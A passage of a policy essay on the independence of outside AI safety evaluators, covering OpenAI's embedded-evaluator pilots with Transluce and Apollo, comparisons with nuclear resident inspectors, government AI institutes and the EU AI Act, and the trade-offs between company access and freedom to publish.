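| The board | Prompt, unfiltered communication | The full report goes to a board safety committee, which Transluce can also contact directly |
| Openness about terms | Public account of access and conditions | Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

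The pilot does well on payment and openness but much less well on access and publication. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the case for embedding rests largely on dangers that arise before release. If Transluce finds such a danger, it will report it to the board committee but not to the public.

Apollo has a team of six people and four months to do its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress information unnoticed, but an employee's warning could still stay secret.

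Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

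The dispute grew in early December. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this claim a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The public at least knows about the disagreement. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), whereas an ordinary confidentiality agreement might have kept it silent.

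Anthropic gives METR access similar to an employee's and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. But broad access doesn't guarantee full publication, as Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

Embedding evaluators in a company mainly addresses its control over information. It leaves the company several other means of influence and could strengthen one of them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if it annoys OpenAI. The letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but does not mention employees who help them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been its technical contact for outside investigators.

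Embedding could also strengthen agenda capture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. This makes an assessment precise, but it gives the developer a large say in which questions evaluators ask. OpenAI's pilots focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An evaluator could do this work perfectly without learning anything about how the finished product affects workers or lonely teenagers.

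### Who employs the inspector

Bak-Coleman points out that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch daily operations and talk to staff. The inspectors are federal employees, and a plant's owner can't choose or remove them. The commission can also order a reactor to shut down.

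Each member of Transluce's evaluation team needs approval from OpenAI, which screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, and nuclear inspectors need clearance too. But a company that can reject individuals could use security as an excuse to keep out a harsh critic. OpenAI can also decline to renew the arrangement, and Transluce has no power to stop a dangerous project.

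The ultimate source of the money may matter less than these powers. The nuclear commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but the fees are compulsory and go to the agency, so a company can't punish an inspector by withholding them. AI companies could similarly pay a levy to a public body that chose the evaluators and set their terms. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies, which protects it from one kind of pressure, but the companies can still decide whether to give it access.

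Working for a regulator doesn't prevent capture either. Olney hoped that the public officials regulating the railroads would come to share the railroads' views. Inspectors who spend years at one site may grow close to the people they watch, so the nuclear commission limits how long they stay. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can check a plant against the conditions of its licence. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify an AI system as safe.

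Outside inspection can be worthwhile even if the inspectors are imperfect. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported that independent evaluations had proved necessary in other fields and that organisations may judge themselves too leniently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when they are appropriate.

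### Government institutes and the law

Government institutes can pay evaluators with public money and protect classified information, which helps when they test whether a model could assist with weapons. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given the American and British institutes early access to its o3 model. The American institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. The British institute tested those as well as its chemical capabilities, its ability to act autonomously and an early version of its safeguards.

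But this access has depended on the companies' cooperation, and voluntary access can easily lapse. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 forum post, reports that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seems to have had no special access for about a year. A government institute has more standing than a nonprofit, but if it relies on companies' goodwill, it has a similar reason to avoid offending them.

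The law is firmer in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand technical access, including to source code. These powers are the closest existing equivalent to nuclear inspection, though the act doesn't require a permanent inspector in each company or give academics a right of entry. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't define the term and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. They propose a standard way to describe levels of access, which would at least make promises like Altman's easier to check.

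In the United States, outside evaluation still depends largely on companies' promises. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, but it does not give outside researchers the right to test models.

Public bodies have their own interests. A government that wants a strong national AI industry may not welcome a report that its leading company is reckless, and ministers can change an institute's agenda. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which leaves much of AI ethics to others. Public grants can also be withdrawn, which could leave a researcher who gave up company money for one with neither. Bak-Coleman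 and colleagues report that the US government has cut or abolished funding for research on social media, especially misinformation.

### The price of independence

Researchers who refuse all help from companies may have to study weaker or older models, so their work could be free of company influence and still miss the most serious dangers. Those who accept access may see those dangers but be unable to publish the evidence. No funding rule removes this trade-off, although a law requiring companies to give researchers access would reduce it.

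Researchers can also divide the work, with an embedded evaluator finding a problem in a released model and publishing enough detail for outsiders with no company ties to repeat the test. Agreement between them would be much more convincing than either result alone. Outsiders can't repeat tests on unreleased models, which is another reason to object to secrecy about them. A company could make its evaluators more credible by admitting at least two with different funders and opinions, and letting each see the other's evidence.

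How much access a critic needs depends on the question. Finding out whether a company's training rewards deception, or whether its staff ignored a warning, requires internal records. Studying a product's long-term effects on users requires usage data or enough money to recruit participants. Critics can often test for bias using the public version of a product, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in their audit of facial analysis software.

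Much technology criticism doesn't require access to a company's models. A scholar can interview the people who label training data, trace who owns a data centre, read a company's share prospectus or argue that its contracts break competition law. These critics can be wrong about what the technology does, and they should ask people who have tested it. But access would hinder many of them more than it helped. A labour researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement to see an unreleased model would learn little about working conditions, and might then need the company's permission to write about what its employees had said.
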